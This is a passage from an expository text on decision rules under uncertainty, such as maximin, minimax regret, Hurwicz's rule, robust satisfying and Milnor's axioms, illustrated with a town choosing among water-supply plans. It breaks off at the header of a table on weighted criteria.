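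Plan B, the minimax regret choice, is best only when p falls within a range about 0.02 wide, and even there it leads by at most a quarter of a point, so a Bayesian would rarely have a reason to choose it. Its supporters can reply that it is within 12 points of the best plan for any p up to about 0.8.

The table also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If a severe drought has a 20 per cent chance, plan D is best when the chance of a moderate drought is below about 47 per cent, and plan C is best when it is higher. The town may therefore need rough estimates of both probabilities.

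### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg looked for cases where sensible people would not want to obey Savage's axioms. In his two-urn example, many people who prefer the known urn would still choose it for a bet on red if it held 49 red balls and 51 black ones.

His other example tests the sure-thing principle directly. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the player chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

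| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer bet I, which wins on exactly 30 balls, to bet II, which could win on anywhere from 0 to 60. They also prefer bet IV, which wins on exactly 60, to bet III, which could win on anywhere from 30 to 90.

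These choices break the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays the same under I as under II, and the same under III as under IV, so the yellow column should not affect either choice. Without that column, III is identical to I and IV is identical to II, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. No probabilities fit these choices either, because preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black, and preferring IV to III implies the opposite.

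Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret do not explain these choices. Both bets in each pair have a worst result of $0, a best result of $100 and the same largest regret, so all three rules rank them equally.

Ellsberg's own explanation is a soft rule adapted from Hodges and Lehmann. It works like the mean-worst mix, but takes the average under the player's best-guess probabilities and replaces the lowest payoff with the lowest expected payoff under any probabilities the player finds reasonable. The weight on the average, ρ, measures confidence in the best guess. Suppose the player guesses that black and yellow are equally common, treats every mixture as possible, and has a ρ of 1/4. Bets I to IV then score about $33, $8, $42 and $67, which matches the common choices. If the player draws a few sample balls and ρ rises to 3/4, bet II rises to $25 and bet III to $58, so the preferences weaken.

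Ellsberg uses *ambiguity* to mean uncertainty about how far to trust one's own probabilities. More information does not always reduce it, because sources can conflict.

### Is it irrational to break the axioms?

Savage offered his axioms as rules that people would want to follow after thinking about them, so people who understand the axioms and still reject them are a more serious problem for him than people who break them carelessly. Ellsberg tried his examples on leading theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa broke them but felt guilty about it. Savage himself was among those who broke the axioms and kept their choices after reconsidering. The survey was informal, but it shows that some experts still violate the axioms.

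Raiffa answered with two gambles in which a coin toss decides which bet the player gets. The first gives bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and the second gives bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone with the common preferences would get the better bet from the first gamble however the coin lands, and so should prefer it. But both gambles offer an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball, so they are equivalent.

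Ellsberg did not accept that this settled the matter. One possible defence is that the coin protects the player from the unknown mixture only until it lands, so a player could be indifferent between the two gambles beforehand and still prefer bet I to bet II after seeing heads. The drawback is that this defence rejects the natural idea that a gamble is better if it leads to something better in every case. But that idea is closely related to the sure-thing principle, so Raiffa's argument will mostly persuade people who already accept Savage's reasoning.

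Bayesians also object that a cautious rule counts bad possibilities twice, since the probabilities already include them. Ellsberg imagines a cautious person replying that they would trust their best guess in a bet for pennies, but want to know more when the stakes are high. Suppose the town's best guess for a severe drought is 30 per cent, but 50 per cent seems almost as reasonable. Plan D is 3.7 points ahead of plan C at 30 per cent and 6.5 points behind it at 50 per cent, so a cautious town might choose C. A Bayesian could answer that if both figures are reasonable, the town's real estimate is nearer 40 per cent, where plan C has the highest expected payoff. In this case, averaging the estimates protects the town as well as the cautious rule does. Averaging could not replace the cautious rule in the urn example, where no probabilities fit the choices people commonly make.

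Ellsberg admits that his rule favours familiar policies over new ones, because the odds of success are usually less clear for new ones. That could be a serious drawback for a town that needs to change how it gets its water.

The dispute continued long after 1961. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that Savage's case for his axioms relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so his defenders cannot dismiss the evidence about how people choose. On the other side, Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose argument Nehring discusses, challenge the mainstream view among ambiguity researchers that the choices in Ellsberg's examples are rational. The examples make it hard to maintain that anyone who refuses to use probabilities is simply confused, though they do not show that using them is wrong.

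### Unearned certainty

Manski's complaint concerns evidence rather than consistency. He criticises policy analysts for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions based on weak data and unsupported assumptions. He thinks they are tempted to do this because scientists reward striking findings and the public wants simple answers. His Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. A single set of probabilities for the river is a very strong assumption, so an expected payoff of 50.8 points is mostly a guess, even though it can look like a measurement.

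Manski's alternative is partial identification, which reports a range. In one of his examples, records from three doctors give ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1 for a patient's chance of survival. If we can credibly assume that all three groups of patients have the same chance, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6, where the three ranges overlap.

The town could treat its forecasts the same way. If the evidence supports a 40 to 70 per cent chance of a severe drought, and the other scenarios are equally likely, plan C is best across that range and the town needs no further rule. If the evidence supports only 30 to 50 per cent, D, B or C could be best. A Bayesian would pick a probability within that range, while Manski would use a rule such as minimax regret.

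Bayesians can fairly reply that guessing a probability is not dishonest if the planner calls it a guess and shows what happens under other guesses. That answers the charge of false certainty, but it doesn't give residents with different views a reason to accept the planner's probability.

### Robust satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting something good enough instead of looking for the best. *Robust satisficing* means choosing the option that reaches an acceptable level in the most scenarios. Analysts who use RAND's Robust Decision Making often recommend it, and the Bureau of Reclamation used a similar standard to rank its Colorado River options.

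Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust satisficing differs from Simon's method. Simon's chooser examines options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one, while a robust satisficer compares all the options at once. If several options reach the acceptable level equally often, the robust satisficer can decide between them on other grounds, such as by rejecting any that are dominated.

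The table shows how many of the three scenarios each of the town's plans passes at different acceptable levels.

| Lowest acceptable payoff | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | A, B and C tie |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | A and C tie |
| 35 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B, C and D tie |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |

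Raising the threshold from 40 to 41 moves plan A from first place to last. Plan C never wins alone. If the taps run dry below 35 points, the town has a good reason to use 35, and plan A is the clear choice. Without such a reason, an official can favour A, B or D by adjusting the threshold, much as one could by adjusting λ in the mean-worst mix.

Like the percentile criterion, the rule ignores how badly an option fails.

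The rule also has no record of long-term success. Mogensen and Thorstad note that planners have used these methods only recently, for policies whose effects will take decades to appear. They therefore look for a justification in principle, and find one in voting theory.

### Probabilities as voters

In this comparison, each possible set of probabilities is a voter and each option is a candidate. Starr's domain criterion is like an ordinary election, in which each voter votes only for their favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which voters vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

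In an ordinary election, similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the engineers add a second design for the large reservoir, with payoffs of 0, 40 and 124. The original design, plan D, falls from 45 to about 28 per cent of the vote because many of its voters prefer the new one. Plan C then wins with about 44 per cent, although it is no better than before.

Approval voting avoids this if the standard of acceptability is fixed. If voters approve of any plan with an expected payoff of at least 50, plan B wins with about 60 per cent approval, although it is the favourite of very few voters. Plans C and D each get about 51 per cent, and plan A gets none. The second reservoir design does not change these figures.

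RAND's analysts usually judge whether a result is acceptable by its regret, so that the chosen strategy will not look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Whether a result is acceptable therefore depends on which other options are available. If the town accepts any regret up to 30 points, plans B and C tie because each is acceptable in two scenarios. Removing plan D lowers the best payoff in scenario 3 from 126 to 84, which makes B acceptable there too and breaks the tie in its favor. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold for this reason. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect nobody could have prevented would still be a catastrophe, even though every option would have little or no regret.

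Their argument supports robust satisficing over Starr's rule, but not over every alternative. They acknowledge that other voting methods may be better than both, and many of those need no threshold.

### Probabilities through the back door

The main objection to robust satisficing is that it relies on the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. Counting scenarios gives each one the same weight. If the town replaces every acceptable payoff with 1 and every other payoff with 0, robust satisficing becomes Laplace's rule. With a threshold of 50, plan B's payoffs become 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3, while plans C and D each average 1/3. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues noted this equivalence in 1972 for a similar measure of robustness.

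The rule therefore has the same weakness as Laplace's. With a threshold of 60, plans B, C and D tie, but C wins if the engineers divide the moderate drought into two scenarios.

Counting sets of probabilities instead of scenarios may not help. Savage observed that anyone who assigns probabilities to several sets of probabilities can average those sets into one. If the town treats every possible set as equally likely to be correct, the average gives each scenario a probability of 1/3. The town should then follow Laplace's rule and build plan D, not plan B.

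Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the sets of probabilities may together describe a state of opinion that the evidence leaves unsettled, rather than being rival theories of which exactly one is correct. The share of sets that favour a plan would then not be a probability. But they note that supporters of these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply is unavailable when the town counts scenarios, because exactly one scenario will turn out to be true. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer in that case, which is the more common one in practice.

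## Consistency conditions that no rule meets in full

Savage's axioms set a standard of consistency that only expected value meets. People who reject those axioms still need some standard, because a rule that changes its choice for no good reason is hard to trust. Milnor studied conditions that do not require probabilities. Each seems reasonable by itself, but no rule meets all of them.

### Three changes to the town's table

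Suppose the farmers refuse to sell any water, so the town has to drop plan C. The best payoff in scenario 2 falls from 84 to plan B's 55. Plan B's largest regret is still 42, because it occurs in scenario 3, but plan D's falls from 48 to 40. Minimax regret therefore switches from B to D, although it had ranked C joint last and the payoffs of B and D have not changed. The other rules score each plan only on its own payoffs, so they rank A, B and D as before.

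Now suppose all four plans are available again, and the engineers list scenario 1 twice, once for droughts caused by low snowfall and once for droughts caused by hot summers. Each plan has the same payoff in both. With equal weights on the four scenarios, the averages are 40 for plan A, 44.75 for B, 47 for C and 40.5 for D, so the best plan by equal-weight average changes from D to C. The best plan by the mean-worst mix with λ = 1/2 changes from C, which now scores 39.5, to A, which still scores 40. Maximin and minimax regret give the same choices as before, because each plan's lowest payoff and largest regret are unchanged.

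Finally, if the national government promises emergency supplies worth 60 points in a severe drought (scenario 1), whatever the town builds, the lowest payoffs across the original three scenarios become 40 for plan A, 55 for B, 40 for C and 36 for D. Maximin switches from A to B, and the mean-worst mix switches from C to B. The equal-weight average still selects D, because every plan's average rises by 20. Minimax regret still selects B, because every payoff in scenario 1, including the best, rises by 60 points, which leaves the regrets unchanged.

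| Rule | Original table | Without plan C | Scenario 1 listed twice | 60 points added in scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A | A | A | B |
| Minimax regret | B | D | B | B |
| Mean-worst mix, λ = 1/2 | C | A | A | B |
| Equal-weight average | D | D | C | D |
| Hurwicz's rule, α = 0.3 | C | A | C | B |

The mean-worst mix and Hurwicz's rule choose A in the second column only because their first choice is gone. Each rule in the table responds to at least one of the three changes in a way that someone could call inconsistent.

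Changing the menu can have a larger effect than it does here. Cordone gives an example with four options measured in costs. Adding a fifth moves one of the original four from joint last to first under the regret rule, while the new option ties for last.

### Milnor's ten conditions

In plain words, Milnor's conditions are:

- *Ordering*: the rule ranks all the options on a menu, and the ranking is transitive.
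- *Symmetry*: the names and order of the options and scenarios make no difference.
- *Strong domination*: an option that is better than another in every scenario ranks above it.
- *Continuity*: if one option ranks at least as high as another while the payoffs move closer and closer to certain values, it still does when they reach those values.
- *Linearity*: the ranking stays the same if every payoff in the table is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same number added to it.
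- *Row adjunction*: adding an option does not change how the others rank.
- *Special row adjunction*: the same holds, but only for a new option that is not the sole best in any scenario.
- *Column linearity*: adding the same number to every option's payoff in one scenario does not change the ranking.
- *Column duplication*: listing a scenario twice does not change the ranking.
- *Convexity*: if two options rank equally, an option that pays halfway between them in every scenario ranks at least as high.

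The three changes to the town's table test row adjunction, column duplication and column linearity. The next table shows which conditions each rule meets. For each rule, "key" marks a set of conditions that only that rule meets in full, and "yes" marks the other conditions it meets. Milnor did not cover the mean-worst mix, but its column follows from its formula when λ is strictly between 0 and 1.

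| Condition | Equal-weight average | Maximin | Hurwicz's rule | Minimax regret | Mean-worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | key | key | key | key | yes |
| Symmetry | key | key | key | key | yes |
| Strong domination | key | key | key | key | yes |
| Continuity | yes | key | key | key | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | key | yes | yes |
| Row adjunction | key | key | key | no | yes |
| Special row adjunction | yes | yes | yes | key | yes |
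| Column linearity | key | no | no | key | no |
| Column duplication | no | key | key | key | no |
| Convexity | yes | key | no | key | yes |

In *Decision Processes*, a review of the book in which Milnor's study appeared, Suppes (1955) called the study the most substantial contribution to its part of the book. Counting the conditions that each rule fails would be a poor way to choose a rule, because the conditions are not equally important.

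The mean-worst mix fails two conditions because it combines two rules with different weaknesses. Its average depends on how many times the engineers list a scenario, and its lowest payoff depends on which scenario is the worst. The town could avoid the first problem by giving severe droughts a total weight of 1/3, however many kinds the engineers list. But if they listed two kinds, each would have a weight of 1/6 while the other scenarios kept 1/3, so the rule would no longer meet symmetry.

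### From a short list to maximin

Milnor's proof that seven of the conditions lead to maximin has two main steps. For plan D, which pays 0, 36 and 126, the first step shows that the middle payoff cannot matter, and the second shows the same for the highest payoff.

For the first step, take two scenarios and two options, one paying 0 and 126 and the other 126 and 0. By symmetry, they rank equally. If the first scenario is listed twice, the options pay 0, 0, 126 and 126, 126, 0, and by column duplication they still rank equally. Symmetry also makes 126, 126, 0 as good as 0, 126, 126, since only the order of the payoffs differs. Row adjunction allows all these options to be compared on one menu, so 0, 0, 126 is as good as 0, 126, 126. In every scenario, Plan D pays at least as much as 0, 0, 126 and no more than 0, 126, 126, so it must rank equally with both.

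This step does not use convexity. A simplified version appears in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, as part of a proof that only the best and worst payoffs can count.

The second step is to compare 0, 0, 126 with 0, 126, 0. They rank equally by symmetry, so by convexity the option halfway between them, 0, 63, 63, ranks at least as high. It cannot rank higher, because 0, 126, 126 is as good as the two original options and nowhere worse than 0, 63, 63. So lowering the highest payoff from 126 to 63 does not change the ranking. Repeating the argument lowers this payoff to 31.5, then to 15.75, and so on towards 0. By continuity, plan D is only as good as an option that pays 0 in every scenario.

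The argument works for any option, so each one is as good as a guarantee of its lowest payoff. Strong domination ranks guaranteed payoffs by size, so the resulting rule is maximin.

Convexity looks like a mild preference for hedging. It leads to extreme caution in this proof only because the first step has already removed the middle payoffs from consideration. The mean-worst mix also satisfies convexity, but it fails column duplication, so the proof does not apply to it. Someone who likes hedging but finds maximin too extreme therefore has a reason to question column duplication.

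Milnor's proof uses payoffs halfway between two others, so the size of the gaps between payoffs matters. Maskin found it odd for a theory without probabilities to rely on payoffs whose scale comes from preferences over lotteries. He replaced convexity with a condition that uses only the order of the payoffs. If a rule selects two options, it must also select any option that lies between them in every scenario. Maximin is still the only rule that meets all the conditions, as long as there is always another possible outcome between any two that differ in value. Maskin also showed that continuity can be replaced with a weak dominance condition. The rule must then still select from the options with the highest minimum payoff, but it may break ties.

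### Changing the list

Replacing convexity with linearity turns the list of conditions for maximin into the list for Hurwicz's rule. The first step of the proof still applies, so only an option's lowest and highest payoffs count. An option whose lowest payoff is 0 and whose highest is 1 is as good as some guaranteed payoff α. Linearity extends this equivalence to every other pair of lowest and highest payoffs. If α is 0.3, an option whose payoffs range from 20 to 120 must be as good as a guaranteed 50.

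Five conditions are enough to derive equal weighting, and column linearity is the decisive one. Suppose option X pays 2 and 10 in two scenarios, and option Y pays 6 in both. Column linearity permits subtracting 2 from both payoffs in the first scenario and 6 from both in the second without changing the ranking. X now pays 0 and 4, while Y pays 4 and 0, so they rank equally by symmetry. The conditions therefore require a tie between two options with the same average, although Y is much safer. Similar steps work for more scenarios.

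This result also shows that no rule can meet all ten conditions, because any rule that meets the five for equal weighting must be the equal-weight average, which fails column duplication. Cordone reaches the same conclusion in lecture slides, using a list of seven conditions.

Maskin derived equal weights in another way, from linearity, continuity, strict dominance and the condition that a rule disregard any scenario in which all options do equally well. Someone who wants to avoid probabilities can thus end up assigning equal ones by accepting a few conditions that don't involve probabilities.

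Minimax regret satisfies column linearity and column duplication, so it cannot fully satisfy row adjunction. The proof starts by adding a constant to the payoffs in each scenario so that the best payoff is the same in all of them. For the town, the constants are 86 points in scenario 1 and 42 in scenario 2.

| Plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 82 | 40 | 40 |
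| B | 106 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| C | 118 | 126 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 86 | 78 | 126 | 78 |

Each payoff is now 126 minus the plan's regret in that scenario, so maximin on the new table selects the minimax regret choice, plan B. The rest of the proof follows the one for maximin. Any new options must leave the best payoff in each scenario unchanged, so the proof uses special row adjunction instead of the full condition.

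### The independence axiom

Column linearity is hard to justify directly, and Puppe and Schlag think it has little intuitive appeal. Following Chernoff, they use the *independence axiom* from expected utility theory instead. It requires that a preference between two options not change when the chooser mixes each, in the same proportions, with a common third option. According to Stoye (2011), this axiom is what selects minimax regret over maximin.

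Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the national government will overrule the town and build its own scheme, which yields 80, 0 and 40 in the three scenarios. The town's choice matters only if the government does not intervene. The independence axiom therefore requires the town to choose the same plan as it would if the government could not intervene.

Minimax regret meets this requirement because the possible government scheme halves every regret. Maximin fails it by switching from plan A to plan C. The expected payoffs in the three scenarios are now 60, 20 and 40 for plan A and 56, 42 and 40 for plan C, and plan C's minimum of 40 is the highest of the four plans.

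A defender of maximin can justify this switch. The government's scheme does badly in a moderate drought and plan C does well in one, so C protects the town against both uncertainties together. A supporter of independence would answer that the town will never have both C and the government's scheme, so one cannot make up for the other. The strength of that answer depends partly on whether the town assesses its position before or after it learns what the government will do, which is a question about consistency over time.

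Maximin meets Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker condition of certainty independence, which applies only when the third option has the same value in every scenario. A rule that meets both full independence and row adjunction, along with the usual conditions of ordering, continuity and dominance, must maximise expected value for some assignment of probabilities to the scenarios. Maximin escapes this result because it violates full independence, and minimax regret does so because adding an option can change how it ranks the others, which violates row adjunction.

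### Scenarios with different ranges of payoffs

These proofs rely heavily on symmetry, and Puppe and Schlag show that they can do so only if different scenarios can produce some of the same payoffs. Suppose every payoff a firm could get in a recession is lower than every payoff it could get in a boom. Swapping a recession payoff with a boom payoff is then impossible, because neither can occur in the other scenario. Symmetry therefore does not limit how a rule weighs the two scenarios, and the firm can ignore the recession without breaking any of Milnor's conditions.

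They require the ranges to overlap, meaning that the best possible result in each scenario must be strictly better than the worst possible result in every other. They also add certainty independence, which lets them shrink all the payoffs into the shared range without changing any preference. Milnor's proof then works within that range, and maximin is again the only rule that meets the conditions.

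Minimax regret also needs the overlap, although it compares payoffs only within a scenario. It treats a loss of 42 points in one scenario as worse than a loss of 40 in another, and symmetry justifies comparing the two losses directly.

The condition is easy to meet if the chooser can buy insurance or has a fallback that gives the same payoff in every scenario. The town's table is a borderline case. Payoffs run from 0 to 40 in scenario 1 and from 40 to 126 in scenario 3, so the ranges share only the value 40, and Puppe and Schlag show with another example that sharing one endpoint is not enough. But the condition covers every possible result, including results of plans not on the menu. If a badly designed plan could score 30 even when the river holds up, the ranges would overlap.

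### Splitting scenarios or respecting dominance

The first step of Milnor's proof makes 0, 0, 126 exactly as good as 0, 126, 126, although the second option dominates the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses the same kind of example to prove that no transitive rule can meet all of row adjunction, symmetry, column duplication and strict dominance, which requires an option to rank above any option it dominates.

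Gustafsson directs this result at critics of equal weighting. The economist Ken Binmore, for instance, considers it a fatal problem for Laplace's rule that its choices depend on how scenarios are divided. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule has this problem, because a rule can avoid it only by violating an even more compelling condition. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule violate strict dominance, while leximin satisfies it but depends on how scenarios are divided. Minimax regret violates both strict dominance and row adjunction. Like the equal-weight average, the mean-worst mix with λ above zero satisfies strict dominance but violates column duplication.

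The result is more damaging for some rules than for others. Maximin violates strict dominance only by ranking a dominated plan as tied with one that dominates it, and a town could fix that by rejecting any dominated plan after applying the rule. Ties would then no longer be transitive, but this would do little harm in a single choice. By contrast, splitting a scenario can change the choice under the equal-weight average from plan D to plan C.

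Mosquera and colleagues avoid the conflict by replacing the requirement that a rule exclude dominated options. They instead require a rule that selects an option to also select every option that dominates it. Maximin always meets this condition, because a dominating option's lowest payoff is at least as high. But the condition is too weak for someone who must pick one plan, because it still allows the rule to select the dominated option.

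### Should the menu matter?

Economists usually call row adjunction the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Its supporters argue that adding an option nobody will choose is no reason to change one's mind about the others. For example, the payoffs of plans B and D depend on the river and the reservoirs, not on whether farmers are willing to sell water.

Chernoff made a version of this condition one of his postulates. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz 2011, first published in 1972) uses a stronger version to describe complete ignorance. Both versions require that an option selected from a long menu still be selected from a shorter one that includes it. When a menu grows, Chernoff's version lets new options displace an earlier choice only if the rule selects at least one of them. Arrow and Hurwicz also require that two options selected together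 from the shorter menu be either both selected or both rejected on the longer one.

Minimax regret violates both versions on the town's table. It selects plan D when C is unavailable, but switches to B when C is added. In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2015) calls minimax regret "a non-starter for a theory of rational decision" for this reason, but notes that Manski has defended it vigorously.

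Under min-max regret, a council that eliminated plans two at a time would build the large reservoir, plan D, but one that compared all four plans together would build the small one, plan B. In a choice between D and B alone, D's largest regret is 20 and B's is 42. Against plan A, D's is 40 and A's is 86, and against plan C, D's is 48 and C's is 86, so D wins every two-way comparison.

Pairwise comparisons under minimax regret can form a cycle. If X yields 0, 4 and 5 in three scenarios, Y yields 4, 5 and 0, and Z yields 5, 0 and 4, then the rule selects X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

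The rule's dependence on the menu also leaves it open to manipulation. Suppose the council is choosing between A, B and D, and a member who wants B proposes another plan with payoffs of 0, 84 and 0. The new plan cannot win, because its largest regret is 126, but it raises D's largest regret from 40 to 48, so the rule switches from D to B. Special row adjunction limits this tactic, because a decoy works only if it is better than every other plan in some scenario. The council could also refuse to list a plan that nobody could carry out.

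Supporters of regret can reply that plan C is relevant because it shows what the town could achieve. In a moderate drought, a town that had built plan D would get 36 points. That would be 48 points short of the best available plan if the farmers had been willing to sell water, but only 19 points short if they had not. A town that wants to limit avoidable losses has to know which losses it can avoid, and that depends on which plans are available. Doctors reason in a similar way when a new drug becomes the best treatment for one possible illness, because failing to treat that illness well is then a more serious mistake.

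This differs from cases where people learn something about the world from the menu. If a builder starts offering flood-proof houses, a buyer may infer that floods are common in the area and prefer a house on a hill to one by the river. Anyone could accept that change of mind, because the buyer has learned something about the two houses. The town learns nothing about plans B and D when C disappears, so a defense of regret has to appeal to the value of avoiding missed opportunities.

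Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign that someone perceives ambiguity. This fits minimax regret, where an unchosen option can affect how the others rank only when the chooser doubts the probabilities. Such doubts explain the menu's influence but do not justify it, since maximin and the mean-worst mix also respond to them without depending on the menu.

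The two rules are harder to tell apart when the menu is fixed. In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz consider an agent whose information may rule out different scenarios. An observer knows what the agent would choose for each list of remaining scenarios, but not how the agent values the results. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if some set of values makes these choices fit maximin, some set also makes them fit minimax regret, and vice versa.

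Minimax regret is maximin with each payoff replaced by minus the regret. Someone who minimises regret could therefore say that missed opportunities are part of how good a result is. Critics can accept this for a fixed menu of plans and still object that adding or removing another plan can then change the value of plan D.

### Which conditions bind someone who chooses once?

Puppe and Schlag separate conditions on a single menu (ordering, symmetry, domination and convexity) from conditions that compare choices across menus (continuity, column duplication, row adjunction and independence). The town will choose from only one table, so it could ask why it should matter what it would choose from other tables. Dominitz and Manski's prescriptive approach gives it some reason to ask this.

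But two tables can describe the same choice. Listing severe droughts twice doesn't change the river, the plans or what the engineers know. A town that builds plan D when the table has three scenarios and plan C when it has four is basing its choice on how the table was written. Column duplication therefore matters even to someone who chooses only once, and users of the equal-weight average or the mean-worst mix need a reason for dividing the scenarios as they do.

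Whether failing column linearity is a serious flaw depends on what the extra 60 points represent. If they reflect only a lower baseline for measuring benefits, the choice is the same as before and the town should not change its plan. If they are real emergency supplies, a severe drought is no longer the town's greatest danger, so a cautious town has good reason to reconsider. In that case, failing the condition is only a minor weakness of maximin and the mean-worst mix.

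Symmetry applies only if the town has no view about which scenarios are more likely. If the engineers agree that a moderate drought is more likely than a severe one, swapping the two columns changes the problem, and none of Milnor's lists requires the town to use the corresponding rule.

Row adjunction is the hardest condition to settle. Losing plan C does not change what the town would get from any other plan. A town that cares only about its results has no reason to switch from B to D, and would see the switch as a fault in minimax regret. A town that cares about avoidable losses does have a reason, because fewer losses are now avoidable. Neither town is making a logical mistake, but the second must accept that the order in which it compares plans can affect its choice.

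A town that aims to minimize regret still needs a rule for which plans to include in the calculation. If the council has privately ruled out plan C for political reasons, the plan should still be included, because the town could carry it out. Otherwise the council could change the result by declaring a plan unacceptable. When it is unclear whether a plan is feasible, for instance because the farmers would sell at a higher price, analysts can remove each unchosen plan in turn and report whether the choice changes. Plan B remains the choice if the town drops A or D. If it drops C, the choice changes from B to D, but B's largest regret is then only 2 points higher than D's, so a town that kept B would give up very little by its own standard.

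## How much depends on the list of scenarios

All these rules take the list of scenarios as given, but someone has to choose what goes on it. A rule without probabilities therefore still relies on an all-or-nothing judgement about what is possible, because it gives every scenario on the list full weight, however far-fetched, and ignores the rest.

Dominitz and Manski note that a list with too few scenarios makes some options look dominated when they are not, while a list with too many keeps options that a planner should reject. Either mistake can mislead a planner before any rule is applied. If the town wrongly ruled out a severe drought, for example, plan C would dominate plan A, and the town would discard the recycling plant.

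### Adding a scenario

Suppose an engineer points out that an earthquake could break the town's water pipes. Every plan would do badly in that scenario, with 8 points for plan A, 10 for B, 9 for C and 11 for D. The lowest payoffs across the four scenarios are now 8, 10, 9 and 0, so maximin switches from A to B. It ranks B above A because B scores 2 points more in an earthquake, although A scores 20 points more in a severe drought.

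The mean-worst mix with λ = 1/2 and equal weights also switches to plan B, which scores 26.1 to plan C's 25.1. Minimax regret still selects B, because no plan scores more than 3 points below the best one in an earthquake.

A scenario where the plans differ widely can have the opposite effect. Suppose crop prices collapse and the local farms sell most of their water cheaply. Plan C then scores 150, while A scores 50, B 60 and D 55. If the town adds this scenario to the original three, maximin still chooses plan A and the mean-worst mix still chooses C, because no plan's lowest payoff has changed and C's average has risen. But plan B's largest regret is now 90, compared with 86 for plan C, so minimax regret switches from B to C. It would still choose B if plan C scored 140 instead of 150.

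Adding a scenario can lower an option's guarantee or increase its largest regret, but never the reverse. The town can therefore test whether a proposed scenario is worth arguing about. The scenario can displace plan A under maximin only if A scores less than 32 in it, because no other plan guarantees more than 32. It can displace plan B under minimax regret only if B falls more than 48 points behind the best plan in that scenario, because every other plan has a largest regret of at least 48.

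### Leaving a scenario out

Omissions matter just as much. The table shows what the town would choose if it left out each of the original scenarios in turn.

| Rule | All three scenarios | Without severe drought | Without moderate drought | Without full river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A | B | A | A |
| Minimax regret | B | B | D | C |
| Mean-worst mix, λ = 1/2 | C | B | A | C |
| Equal-weight average | D | D | D | C |

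Minimax regret needs only the moderate drought and the full river to reach plan B.

For many decisions about how much of something to buy, at most two scenarios determine the minimax regret choice. Zachary (2016) proved this in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* for cases where the cost in each scenario is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the amount. Suppose that, at the amount with the smallest maximum regret, buying slightly more would reduce the regret in a scenario where that maximum occurs. Another scenario must then have an equally large regret that would increase, because otherwise buying more would lower the maximum regret. The choice therefore lies where the two regret curves cross, and the other scenarios have no effect unless they become more extreme. The same argument applies to min-max, though possibly with a different pair of scenarios.

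Zachary's example is the British electricity system, where the government must secure generating capacity years before it knows how much the country will need. In 2015 the grid operator applied minimax regret to 19 scenarios, five major ones and 14 variants, and recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Two of the variants, one with low demand and one with cold weather, determined that figure. The operator left out the government's own scenario to keep its report independent, but this did not change the result because that scenario was not extreme.

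In this case the choice of rule hardly mattered, because assigning all 19 scenarios equal probability gives 48.0 gigawatts. But Zachary warns that the extreme scenarios are often relatively minor ones, so analysts need to check them with particular care.

### Degrees of membership

Dominitz and Manski think that simply including or excluding each scenario is too rigid. They propose giving each scenario s a *degree of membership* μ(s), a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (full membership). The term comes from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong partly to a set.

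Degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1, unlike probabilities. If the town doubts that the river will hold up, it can lower that scenario's membership from 1 to 0.1 and leave the other two at 1. With probabilities, it would have to raise at least one of the others.

Dominitz and Manski suggest three properties that a reasonable rule should have:

- *Respect for weak dominance*: counting only scenarios with positive membership, the rule never scores an option below one that it dominates.
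- *Irrelevance of states with zero membership*: payoffs in impossible scenarios have no effect.
- *Respect for degree of membership*: suppose a rule selects an option that would be the best if a particular scenario were true. If that scenario's membership rises and nothing else changes, the rule must still select an option that is best in that scenario.

They then adapt three familiar criteria by multiplying each payoff by the scenario's membership:

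- Weighted expected welfare: max over a of [ Σ μ(s) u(a, s) ]
- Weighted minimax regret: min over a of [ max over s of μ(s) ( u*(s) − u(a, s) ) ]
- Weighted maximin: max over a of [ min over s of μ(s) u(a, s) ]

Weighted expected welfare has all three properties, but it adds little for a finite list. Dividing each membership by the sum of all the memberships turns them into probabilities, and the rule then ranks options by expected value. The other two criteria are new rules, and giving scenario 3, the full river, a membership of 0.1 in the town's list affects them very differently.

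| Plan | Weighted payoff in scenario 3 | Lowest weighted payoff | Weighted regret in scenario 3 | Largest weighted regret |
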